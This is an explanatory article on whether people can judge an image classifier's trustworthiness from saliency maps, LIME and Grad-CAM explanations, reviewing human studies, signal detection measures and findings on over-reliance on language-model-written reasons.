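# Can people judge a classifier's trustworthiness from its saliency maps? How far it depends on telling explanations apart

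## Saliency maps, trust, and what it means to tell explanations apart

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as dog breeds or findings on a chest X-ray. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's millions of numerical weights until its answers match the labels on a large set of example pictures, but people can learn almost nothing from the weights about what in a picture the network relies on.

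A saliency map, or heatmap, is one attempt to make up for this. It is laid over the input image and marks how much each region influenced the classifier's output. It is a form of feature attribution, which is any method that scores each part of an input for its influence. Most saliency maps are post hoc explanations, which people compute after a network is trained instead of building a readable network from the start.

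One of the most common reasons people look at saliency maps is to decide whether to trust the classifier. The maps can help with that only if viewers can notice a difference between those of a sound classifier and those of a defective one. Discriminability is how well people can tell two kinds of explanation apart. Researchers have run experiments on it since 2016, and the results appear to conflict, partly because "telling explanations apart" can mean several things.

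### Class scores and the gradient map

The simplest saliency map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Given an image I, a network computes a class score S_c(I) for each category c and outputs the category with the highest score. A final softmax step usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw scores because the probability of "dog" can rise even if only the score for "cat" has dropped.

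Suppose first that the score were a plain weighted sum of pixel values. With two pixels and a score of 3x₁ − 0.5x₂, brightening the first pixel by one unit raises the score by 3, and brightening the second lowers it by 0.5. The first pixel matters six times as much, and the weights themselves are the explanation. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to any particular image it behaves approximately like one, much as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. The weights of that local approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels:

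w = ∂S_c/∂I, evaluated at the image in question.

To draw the map for a given image and class, one runs a single backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses. This gives the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel in each colour channel. One then takes the absolute values, keeps the largest across the colour channels for each pixel, and displays the result as brightness. A small change to a bright pixel would change the class score a lot.

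Each saliency map belongs to a class as well as to an image, so one photograph has a "cat" map and a "dog" map. Pixels that raise the class score look the same on the map as pixels that lower it. The map describes only the effect of small changes to the pixels, so if the score has levelled off, a region that the score depends on may have a derivative near zero and stay dark. A later method, Integrated Gradients, deals with this last problem by adding up derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one.

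### Spurious signals, and why a good test score can hide them

People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on labelled images held back from training. But a classifier can score well for a bad reason, such as relying on a spurious signal, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a well-known case in which a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays based its predictions on markers specific to the hospital that took the image. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the markers helped predict the label even though they gave no information about the lungs.

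An invented example shows how testing misses this. Half the images come from a hospital where 90% of the X-rayed patients have pneumonia, and half from one where 10% do. A network that reads only the marker, and answers "pneumonia" for the first hospital and "healthy" for the second, is right 90% of the time. Its accuracy is the same on the held-back images, because a random split puts the same markers in both the training and held-back sets. At a third hospital, with neither marker, it has no information to base an answer on. Delzer and Bender write that validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so ordinary accuracy overestimates how well the model will generalise.

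A saliency map lets a viewer check the classifier without images from the third hospital. If the bright region is on the marker in the corner, the map gives the viewer grounds to doubt the classifier, which the accuracy figure could not do. This is the main reason to consult explanations.

However, this check works only when the spurious signal is in a recognisable place and the viewer knows it should be irrelevant. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists several such signals, including chest drains and left/right letter markers on X-rays, and surgeons' ink on photographs of skin. It also reports that networks exploit subtle imaging cues that people cannot see and that may be present across much of a dataset. A fully accurate map of such a network could still show nothing odd.

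### Trust and trustworthiness

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes trust, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the model, though everyday speech treats them as the same. A model is trustworthy relative to a contract, the paper's term for a statement of what the person trusts the model to do. For an image classifier, the contract is normally that it is accurate and will stay so on new data. People can rely on an untrustworthy model, which leads to misuse, or ignore a trustworthy one, which leads to disuse.

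Trust is calibrated when it is high for trustworthy models and low for untrustworthy ones. Jacovi and colleagues add that trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Their example is a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. This user may often be right, since well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but making the model worse would not reduce the trust. They call such trust unwarranted even when the model is good. To test for this, they propose measuring people's trust, changing the model's real trustworthiness (by handicapping it, for instance), and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

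An experiment in which every model is equally good therefore cannot measure calibration. Researchers measure trust through ratings or through behaviour, such as whether people accept a model's answer. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision saw gradient maps from three differently trained networks and rated on a five-point scale whether, based on the explanation, they trusted the classification. These ratings measure trust, but to tell whether that trust is calibrated, one has to compare them with how much trust each network deserved. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura et al. (2026) designed a study to test whether lay people's trust followed a system's objective performance over repeated exposure. They showed participants skin lesions with a melanoma score, a reliability score and an Integrated Gradients map.

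Few studies used to vary the quality of the explanation itself. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 comparative studies of people using AI systems, most of them with explanations. Fifteen measured how trustworthy the model seemed to participants. Only two manipulated how faithfully the explanation reflected the model.

Most experiments also involve no real risk for participants. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task, where a mistake has no consequences for them, measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. That standard is strict, and ratings from people with nothing at stake can still show whether they noticed a defect. But such ratings are weaker evidence of what the same people would do in a clinic.

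### Three differences a map might show

Saliency maps might differ between classes. A method is class-discriminative if, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, its "cat" map highlights the cat and its "dog" map highlights the dog. Maps might also differ between models, so that networks A and B produce different maps for the same photograph and class. A method is model-sensitive if its maps change when the learned weights change. Finally, maps might differ between a single model's right and wrong predictions, so that something about the map indicates an error.

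In each case, a difference can exist in the numbers without being visible to a person. For classes, one of the networks tested in *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) was BagNet, which is built to predict whichever class has the map with the most total evidence, so the predicted class's map necessarily differs from the others. Participants who saw four of these maps picked the predicted class only about half the time when the network was right and about a third of the time when it was wrong, compared with a quarter for guessing. For models, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that randomising a network's weights could remove all agreement in sign between the new Integrated Gradients map and the original, while the two still looked much alike.

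A viewer can also see plainly that two maps differ without knowing which belongs to the better model. Model-sensitivity guarantees only that changing a model's weights changes the map in some way, and retraining a good network from a different starting point changes its weights without necessarily making it worse.

So success with one of these differences does not imply success with the others. Suppose the pneumonia network that reads hospital markers also detects fractures from the shape of the bone. Its "pneumonia" and "fracture" maps would look quite different, so the method would pass as class-discriminative even though the model is defective. Sound and defective models also both make right and wrong predictions. A sound bird classifier may confuse two similar species while properly relying on the beak, and the map of that error will look reasonable. The marker-reading network is correct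 about most patients at its home hospitals, and its maps for those correct answers should cause alarm. A viewer who rejects every map with a bright corner would therefore do well at spotting the bad model but poorly at predicting its mistakes.

A test on real X-rays supports this. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks of different design on images from one American hospital and evaluated each on 303,768 decisions there and at sites in California and Vietnam. The maps, made with Grad-CAM, were model-sensitive. After the researchers reset the final layer's weights, the new maps had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.03 for one network and −0.13 for the other).

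They then tested whether the same maps separated correct positive findings from false ones. For each map, they divided the share of the highlighting that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies, so evenly spread highlighting gives a value of 1. They measured success as the probability that a randomly chosen correct finding gets a higher value than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. At the training hospital, this probability was 0.484 for one network and 0.524 for the other. The distance between a network's score and its decision threshold, a simple measure of confidence that requires no map, reached 0.646 and 0.660.

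Chapagai and colleagues suggest that a confident false finding arises from strong evidence for the disease, which lies in the chest just as it does for a true finding. One network's maps became informative on the Vietnamese images, at 0.618, but a rule fitted at the training hospital was based on the opposite relation and made error detection worse on those images. The study examined one numerical summary of each map and had no human readers. It is evidence that this particular difference was mostly absent from the maps, but it does not show whether a radiologist could find some other clue in them.

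### Sensitivity and criterion

Even when people do respond to explanations, a raw count of their approvals mixes how well they separate good models from bad with how ready they are to approve anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, measures the two separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to catch an AI system's inaccurate or unfair outputs, and the theory fits the approval of models just as well.

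Suppose a viewer sees explanations from a mixture of sound and defective models and approves or rejects each model. Approving a sound model is a hit. Approving a defective one is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of sound models approved, and the false-alarm rate is the share of defective models approved. The theory assumes that every explanation leaves the viewer with an impression of soundness that varies from case to case, that the impressions form one bell curve for sound models and another for defective ones, and that the viewer approves whenever the impression exceeds some cut-off. Two numbers then describe the viewer:

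d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1, and z of 16% is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. A value of 0 means the viewer cannot tell sound from defective, and larger values mean better separation. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative value means the viewer leans towards approval.

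A hypothetical viewer who approves 80% of sound models and 60% of defective ones has z values of 0.84 and 0.25, so d′ is about 0.59 and c about −0.55. A stricter viewer with the same d′ who approves only 50% of sound models would approve about 28% of defective ones, because z of 50% is 0 and the z of the false-alarm rate must therefore be about −0.59.

| | Approves sound models | Approves defective models | Approves overall, if half are sound | Judges correctly | d′ | c |
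|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient viewer | 80% | 60% | 70% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Strict viewer | 50% | 28% | 39% | 61% | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The strict viewer trusts the models less overall but is no better at judging them. This viewer rejects more of the defective models than the lenient viewer does, but also rejects sound models that the lenient viewer accepts. An experimenter who looked only at the defective models would see approvals fall from 60% to 28% and might conclude that the strict viewer had learned to spot the defects.

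The two measures are separate only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out that this assumption cannot be tested with yes-or-no answers, and that if it fails, d′ will shift with the viewer's leniency. Ratings on a scale help because each cut-off gives a pair of hit and false-alarm rates, and the area under the curve through those pairs measures sensitivity however lenient the viewer is. The 0.5-to-1 figures in the X-ray study are areas of this kind, computed from a number taken from the map instead of a person's rating.

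A nonzero criterion can be appropriate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. It gives the standard formula for the best criterion, which depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. A viewer's sensitivity determines how much they gain from using the best criterion. If half of all models are defective and approving a defective model is twice as bad as rejecting a sound one, a viewer with a d′ of 0.59 does best by approving about 19% of sound models and 7% of defective ones. This amounts to rejecting nearly every model, whatever its explanation looks like. Under the same conditions, a viewer with a d′ of 2 does best by approving about 74% of sound models and 9% of defective ones.

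## LIME: short summaries that exposed a wolf detector relying on snow

A gradient map requires access to a network's internal calculations, and it can leave a region dark even when the class score depends on that region. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) avoids both problems by hiding parts of the input and recording how the classifier's output changes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method and reported experiments in which short explanations helped people reject defective classifiers.

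### How LIME builds an explanation

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "wolf". LIME explains the label in five steps:

1. It divides the photograph into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many altered copies of the photograph, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "wolf".
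4. It fits a linear model that predicts these probabilities from which patches are visible, and copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit.
5. It displays only the few patches with the largest weights.

For a text classifier, words take the place of patches. The method never looks inside the classifier, so it works on any type.

The linear model is g(z′) = w · z′. Here z′ is a list with a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each hidden one, and w holds one weight per patch. LIME looks for the weights that minimise

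Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and f(z) is the classifier's probability for z. The factor π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) is close to 1 for copies near the original image x and close to 0 for distant ones, where D measures distance and σ controls how quickly the factor falls. At most K weights can be nonzero. Finding the best K patches exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a regression method that pushes small weights to zero, and then fits their weights by ordinary least squares.

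In an invented example, a picture has three patches: snow, the animal's face and the sky. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.90 for the full picture, 0.20 without the snow, 0.85 without the face and 0.90 without the sky. A linear model with a constant term matches all four values with weights of 0.70 for the snow, 0.05 for the face and 0 for the sky. With K set to 1, the explanation shows only the snow patch, on a grey background.

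LIME explains each class separately. In a companion article, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) show a photograph for which the top prediction of Google's Inception network was "tree frog" and the second was "pool table". LIME highlighted mainly the frog's face for "tree frog" and, for "pool table", its hands and eyes, which look a little like billiard balls on green cloth.

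To check whether LIME's explanations were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple text classifiers that used at most ten known words for any one document. The explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. However, LIME can't express some rules. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of patches can explain because the whole image is sepia.

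### The case for a short list

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that an explanation has to be simple enough for its reader to take in. People can't make sense of even a plain weighted sum if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, but they can read a list of half a dozen and compare it with what they already know about the subject. In their example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. A doctor can judge whether those reasons are sensible without knowing anything about machine learning. They also cite a real dataset in which a patient's ID number happened to predict the diagnosis. Someone looking only at predictions and raw data would find this very hard to notice, but the ID number would appear in the list of reasons.

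A short list of reasons can hide a flaw in a classifier. If the seventh strongest reason is a hospital marker, a list of six will omit it. Each list also covers only one prediction, so a person who wants to judge the whole classifier has to read several, and their judgment will depend a good deal on which ones they read.

Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure for choosing the examples, called submodular pick. It first explains a large set of documents and gives each word j an importance I_j, the square root of the sum of the absolute weights that word has across all the explanations. It then looks for a set V of at most B documents that maximises

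c(V) = Σ I_j, summed over every word that appears in at least one explanation in V.

Each word counts only once, so a second document with the same reasons as the first adds nothing. Finding the best set of documents is computationally hard, so the procedure adds whichever document contributes most at each step. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

### Choosing between two text classifiers

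The first human study used online newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, to tell the topics apart. They trained one on the original posts and the other after removing many features that would not generalise, such as words from the message headers. "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the original training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

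To find out which classifier was really better, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each topic from outside the newsgroups.

| | Accuracy on held-back newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing between the two classifiers by the usual test score would have picked the wrong one. The researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose. The workers had a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. Each saw six documents with the two classifiers' explanations side by side, six words per explanation, and said which classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The study compared two ways of explaining predictions, LIME and a cruder method that deletes influential words until the prediction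 changes. It also compared two ways of choosing the documents, submodular pick and random selection. Each of the four combinations had 100 participants.

Most people chose the better classifier in all four conditions, and submodular pick helped greatly. A blog summary of the work, *Why should I trust you?* (2016), reports that 89% chose correctly using LIME with submodular pick. Most participants said that one classifier clearly used more meaningful words.

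The workers had to pick one of the two classifiers, so a general readiness to approve could not affect the result. Under the signal detection model, 89% correct in a forced choice corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7, which is good separation. But all the workers judged the same pair of classifiers and knew that one was better. An engineer with a single classifier has no cleaner list for comparison. The study also had no group that saw the documents without explanations, though Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which people looked at many mistakes on the same data without noticing the problem.

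### Huskies, wolves and snow

For the second study, the researchers deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students and professors who worked in machine learning or its applications. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels and no explanations. The classifier labeled eight correctly but mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The researchers asked whether participants trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same photographs with LIME explanations and repeated the questions.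 Three independent evaluators decided whether each response mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might use.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second row shows the more impressive change. Before seeing the explanations, even the participants who mentioned snow also speculated about other patterns. Afterwards, nearly everyone identified snow as the real cause, and with much more certainty.

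### Why people caught these defects

Both defects were easy to see and name because snow occupies a definite part of a picture and "Posting" is a single word. In a further experiment, crowd workers unfamiliar with the dataset marked words that the worse text classifier should stop using. They largely agreed on which words did not belong. Of about 200 words selected for removal, 174 were each chosen by at least half the workers.

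They agreed because they already knew the subject. No one needs training to know that snow is irrelevant to whether an animal is a husky or a wolf. A photograph of a skin lesion is harder to judge, since a lay person may not know which features a dermatologist would ignore.

The defects also came up often. The snow rule determined all ten of the husky classifier's answers, and five of the ten photographs had snow or a light background to highlight. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) object that tests of explanations tend to assume people will be shown examples that reveal the fault. They trained a classifier of film reviews on data from which they had removed every negative example containing the word "movie", so that "movie" became a sign of a positive review. On test sentences with the word, accuracy dropped to 47.5%,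 about chance. Such sentences made up less than 3.3% of the data, so someone who read ten explanations chosen at random would have at most a 29% chance of seeing even one that could reveal the fault. Submodular pick partly addresses this problem, and Idahl and colleagues credit it as a rare attempt to do so, but the husky study used ten photographs that its designers had selected.

The husky participants also had strong hints. The ten photographs included two revealing mistakes, and the third question asked participants to guess the rule. Twelve of the 27 had thought of snow before they saw any explanation. Viewers have a harder task when nobody has suggested what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) focused their tests on that situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

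A more serious gap is that the participants never saw a sound classifier. The share who approved the defective one fell from 37% to 11%, but general suspicion, a stricter criterion with no gain in sensitivity, could have caused the same fall. Suspicion alone is less likely because 25 people named snow, but participants might also have rejected a sound wolf detector if its explanations contained some snow. This is a real possibility, since Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution maps can wrongly suggest that a normal model relies on a spurious signal.

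### Short reasons written by language models

A language model can give a reason for a classification in a sentence or two, which is easier to read than a highlighted patch. But this written reason is usually less closely connected to the classifier than LIME's weights, which measure how the output changed when parts of the input were removed. The language model receives the answer first and then writes a justification for it. Recent studies have mostly asked people to use such reasons to judge single predictions, so it matters whether the reason for a wrong answer reads differently from the reason for a right one.

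In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students judged findings that an AI system suggested for chest X-rays. The system was right 70% of the time. When it was wrong, participants who saw only a written reason were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only a saliency map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Participants still liked the written reasons best, and estimated that the version with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although all versions were equally accurate.

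The largest recent trial, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), asked 623 lay people to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Everyone judged 12 photographs with and without help from a classifier that was right about ten of them. One group saw only the classifier's prediction and confidence. The others also saw a saliency map, similar images with the same label, or a reason written by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed with the classifier's help.

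| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Saliency map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reason | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons gave the best overall results only because the classifier was usually right. They made people follow it more whether it was right or wrong, so they didn't improve people's judgement. If people had reacted the same way to a less accurate classifier, written reasons would have done worse than showing the prediction alone once the classifier's accuracy fell below about 58%.

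The quality of the reasons made little difference to how much people trusted them. Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and when the classifier was right, written reasons had a more noticeable advantage over other kinds of explanation among those rated low-quality. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article on the version of the trial that *Nature Medicine* published in 2026, adds that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. Few of the reasons contained invented details. More often, they applied real but ambiguous criteria to features that were only partly present. For one harmless mole that the classifier mistook for melanoma, the written reason was that the two halves did not match. This is a real warning sign of melanoma, and a lay reader cannot know that it was misleading here.

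Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming skin diseases without a list of options. Wrong advice with written reasons did not mislead the physicians in the same way, but the reasons did not clearly help them either. According to the health-technology outlet DHInsights, their accuracy improved by 17.7% with written reasons and 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

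Expertise does not fully protect people from following wrong advice, however. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists diagnoses from GPT-4 in different formats. When given a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, the radiologists followed wrong advice 25% to 31% of the time. When given five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, they followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. These rates come from few cases, since GPT-4 was wrong on five of the 20 in the first format and seven in the second. When given longer, step-by-step reasoning, the radiologists followed wrong advice about as often as with the single diagnosis.

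*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations of right and wrong answers from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 1 on several qualities, then subtracted the average score for wrong answers from the average for right ones. For plausibility, meaning agreement with common sense, the gap averaged 0.011 across three models and three sets of questions, so explanations of wrong answers sounded almost exactly as sensible as explanations of right ones.

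Two other scores did separate them somewhat. One is the share of visual details in the explanation that match the image. The other measures how well the explanation supports the chosen answer over the alternatives. The product of the two had an average gap of 0.161. In one example, a model answered "noon" and mentioned a clock on a building, but not the time it showed.

He and colleagues then asked people to judge answers without seeing the image, as a blind user would have to. On one set of questions, adding the combined score to the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points. They believed fewer wrong answers and also rejected fewer right ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. The improvement came from the number itself, since people did about equally well when the researchers displayed the same scores under a different name or simply as "AI confidence".

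Readers can sometimes tell explanations apart from the text alone, without a score. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself, a flaw that a reader can notice without knowing the subject.

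*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the clearest favourable result, using questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants who saw only the AI's answer agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With written explanations from a language model, the figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, which still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected. The explanations may have helped because an LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check the explanation against the text. A lay person looking at a mole cannot check an explanation this way.

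## Grad-CAM: telling classes apart and picking the stronger network

In the LIME study, most crowd workers could pick the better of two text classifiers from a few short lists of words. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) ran a similar test on image classifiers, using saliency maps instead of word lists. They started from the premise that a good map should be class-discriminative and sharp enough to show details such as a cat's stripes. They tested whether people could tell which class a map belonged to, and then whether people could tell from the maps which of two networks was more accurate. They treated telling classes apart as groundwork for judging networks, but their results suggest that the two are less closely related than they assumed.

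### Weighting feature maps by class

Most image classifiers of the time were convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the picture. Each filter responds to one pattern, and its responses at every position form a grid of numbers called a feature map. Filters in the early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges. Those in the last convolutional layer respond to larger ones, such as parts of objects, and their feature maps still show where each part is. Later layers combine these responses into class scores and lose the positions. Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) therefore uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.

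Let Aᵏ be the k-th feature map, with the value Aᵏᵢⱼ at row i and column j, and let yᶜ be the score for class c before the softmax step. Grad-CAM first works out how much each feature map matters to the class:

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Each derivative measures how much the class score would rise if the filter's response at that position were slightly stronger. Z is the number of positions, so αₖᶜ is the average derivative, a single weight for the whole feature map. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps and keeps the positive part:

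Lᶜ = ReLU( Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ )

Grad-CAM uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because negative values probably belong to other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question.

Suppose a photograph has a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and only two feature maps matter. One responds to whiskers and is 4 on the left and 0 on the right, and the other responds to floppy ears and is 0 on the left and 3 on the right. If the weights for "cat" are 0.5 and −0.4, the weighted sum is 2.0 on the left and −1.2 on the right. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so only the cat is bright. If the weights for "dog" are −0.3 and 0.6, the sum is −1.2 on the left and 1.8 on the right, so only the dog is bright.

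For a given image, Grad-CAM uses the same feature maps for every class and changes only their weights. It can therefore separate two classes only if the network uses different features for them and those features are in different places. A cat and a dog sitting side by side meet both conditions, but "cat" and "lynx" maps of a single animal may not.

### Adding fine detail with Guided Backpropagation

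Grad-CAM maps are coarse. For VGG-16, one of the two networks in the human studies, the map is a 14-by-14 grid, so each value covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a standard 224-by-224 image. A viewer can see that the map highlights the cat, but not what made the network answer "tiger cat" in particular.

Selvaraju and colleagues took the missing detail from Guided Backpropagation, a modified version of the gradient map. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method to show what individual units in a network respond to. Networks apply a ReLU after most layers, so on any given picture some units are active and the rest output zero. An ordinary gradient travelling back through the network passes through the active units and stops at the inactive ones. Guided Backpropagation also stops it wherever it is negative. If gradients of 3 and −2 reach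 two active units and a gradient of 5 reaches an inactive one, ordinary backpropagation passes on 3, −2 and 0, while Guided Backpropagation passes on 3, 0 and 0. Deconvolution, an older related method, stops only negative gradients, whether or not the unit was active, so it passes on 3, 0 and 5.

Springenberg and colleagues point out that the result of Guided Backpropagation is no longer a true gradient. It looks something like a clean line drawing of the objects in the picture, while gradient maps are noisy. But the drawing is nearly the same whichever class is being explained.

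Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, by analysing a simple network with a single layer of random filters. For each patch of the picture, the map is a weighted sum of the filters that respond to that patch. Those filters resemble the patch slightly more than they differ from it, and Guided Backpropagation leaves only positive weights, so with enough filters the sum approximates the patch itself. The class affects only the weights, and those differences average out, so the map for every class is approximately the input picture. With the ordinary gradient, the weights can be positive or negative, so the resemblance cancels out and the map of a random network is noise.

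In a trained network, Guided Backpropagation recovers only part of the picture, because the filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges. But it still filters the picture in much the same way for every class. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 with 10,000 photographs, comparing the maps for two randomly chosen classes each time. The ordinary gradient maps differed far more than the Guided Backpropagation maps did. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but hardly affected the Guided Backpropagation map.

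Guided Grad-CAM combines the two methods by enlarging the Grad-CAM map to the size of the picture and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map. In the example above, the Grad-CAM map for "cat" is zero over the dog, so the product keeps the lines of the cat and erases those of the dog. Grad-CAM determines where the detail appears, but the detail comes from Guided Backpropagation, which mostly redraws the picture. Later tests found that Guided Grad-CAM depends little on a network's learned weights.

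### Which object is this a map of?

For the first human study, Selvaraju and colleagues selected photographs with exactly two categories of object from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They made maps for 90 combinations of image and category, using four methods: Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution, and the product of each with Grad-CAM. They showed the maps, without the original photographs, to 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked which of the two categories each map depicted. Each map received nine answers.

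Someone guessing between two categories would be right half the time. The results also convert to d′. Treat the answer "cat" to a "cat" map as a hit and the answer "cat" to a "dog" map as a false alarm. If workers do not favour either answer, a hit rate of p comes with a false-alarm rate of 1 − p, and since z(1 − p) is −z(p),

d′ = z(p) − z(1 − p) = 2z(p).

For Guided Grad-CAM this gives 2 × z(0.6123), or about 0.57.

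| | Correct category | d′, assuming no bias |
|---|---|---|
| Guesswork | 50% | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 44.44% | −0.28 |
| Deconvolution | 53.33% | 0.17 |
| Deconvolution × Grad-CAM | 60.37% | 0.53 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% | 0.57 |

(The 2017 conference version of the paper gives 61.23% for Deconvolution with Grad-CAM as well. The table uses the figure from the later journal version.)

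Selvaraju and colleagues report that Guided Grad-CAM improved on Guided Backpropagation by 16.79 percentage points. About a third of that difference arises because workers did worse than guessing with Guided Backpropagation. Guided Grad-CAM beat guessing by 11 points. If workers either recognised the category for certain or guessed, they recognised it in about 22% of the Guided Grad-CAM pictures and guessed for the rest.

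The Guided Backpropagation maps probably didn't mislead workers into choosing the wrong answer. Nine people judged each picture, and people looking at the same picture tend to make the same mistake. In the extreme case where all nine always agreed, there would be only 90 independent answers per method. Guessing would then produce a score as low as Guided Backpropagation's 44% about one time in six, but a score as high as Guided Grad-CAM's 61% only about one time in fifty. So Guided Grad-CAM helped people tell classes apart, though not by much, and Guided Backpropagation probably didn't help at all.

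The study didn't test plain Grad-CAM maps, which makes sense given its design, because a coarse heatmap without the photograph underneath would be a coloured blob. The 61% therefore applies to pictures in which workers had to recognise an object from its outlines, and they may have made some of their errors because they couldn't recognise a faint drawing, such as one of a sheep.

### Which network is more reliable?

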